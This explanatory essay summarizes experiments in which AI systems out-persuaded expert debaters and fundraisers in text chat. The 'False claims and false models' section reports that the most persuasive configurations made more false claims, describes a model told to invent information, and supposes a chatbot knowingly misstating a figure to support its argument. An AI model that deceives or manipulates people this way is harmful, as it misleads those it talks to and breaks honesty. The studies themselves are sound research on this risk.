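In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people and AI systems try to persuade British participants of a policy position by text chat. Each participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and others who had chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

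| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead of 4.1 points over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within that experiment, and its lead over the uncoached debaters, measured in the same way, was 6.0 points.

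AI also raised more money than human fundraisers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a fundraiser from a firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So it probably understood what persuades people no better than the debaters did, but it could make many more arguments in the same time.

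Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, so the results may not carry over to people who can close the chat.

### False claims and false models

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in these experiments, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

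In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They used another language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. About 81 per cent of the claims were mostly accurate.

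The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight instructions, but it lowered the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for one version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They also estimated that it would make about four times as many claims as the average combination, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be false, compared with 16 per cent.

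Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive, once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result still agrees with the 2026 experiments, in which true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. A false claim seems to persuade about as much as a true one, so a model that could replace its false claims with as many true ones should be just as persuasive.

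A false statement is also weak evidence of a false internal model. Suppose a chatbot writes that a hospital has 300 beds when it has 500. It may have learned the wrong number, or it may have learned the right one and written another to support its argument. Instructing one of the models to invent facts did not make it more mistaken about the world. The fact-checkers rated only what the systems wrote, so their ratings can't show whether a system had learned the wrong fact or had learned the right one and written something else.

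To persuade, a system has to predict its listener, so a fact such as the number of beds matters only if the listener knows it or will look it up. In the 2025 study, giving models information such as a person's initial opinion, age and party, or training them on it, raised persuasion by only about 0.4 points on average. This suggests that a general idea of what changes people's minds, applied very quickly, was enough to beat the experts. It doesn't show that the models needed no picture of the listener, because they could already learn something about each person from the conversation. A salesperson whose customers check every figure before they pay would also need the figures to be right.
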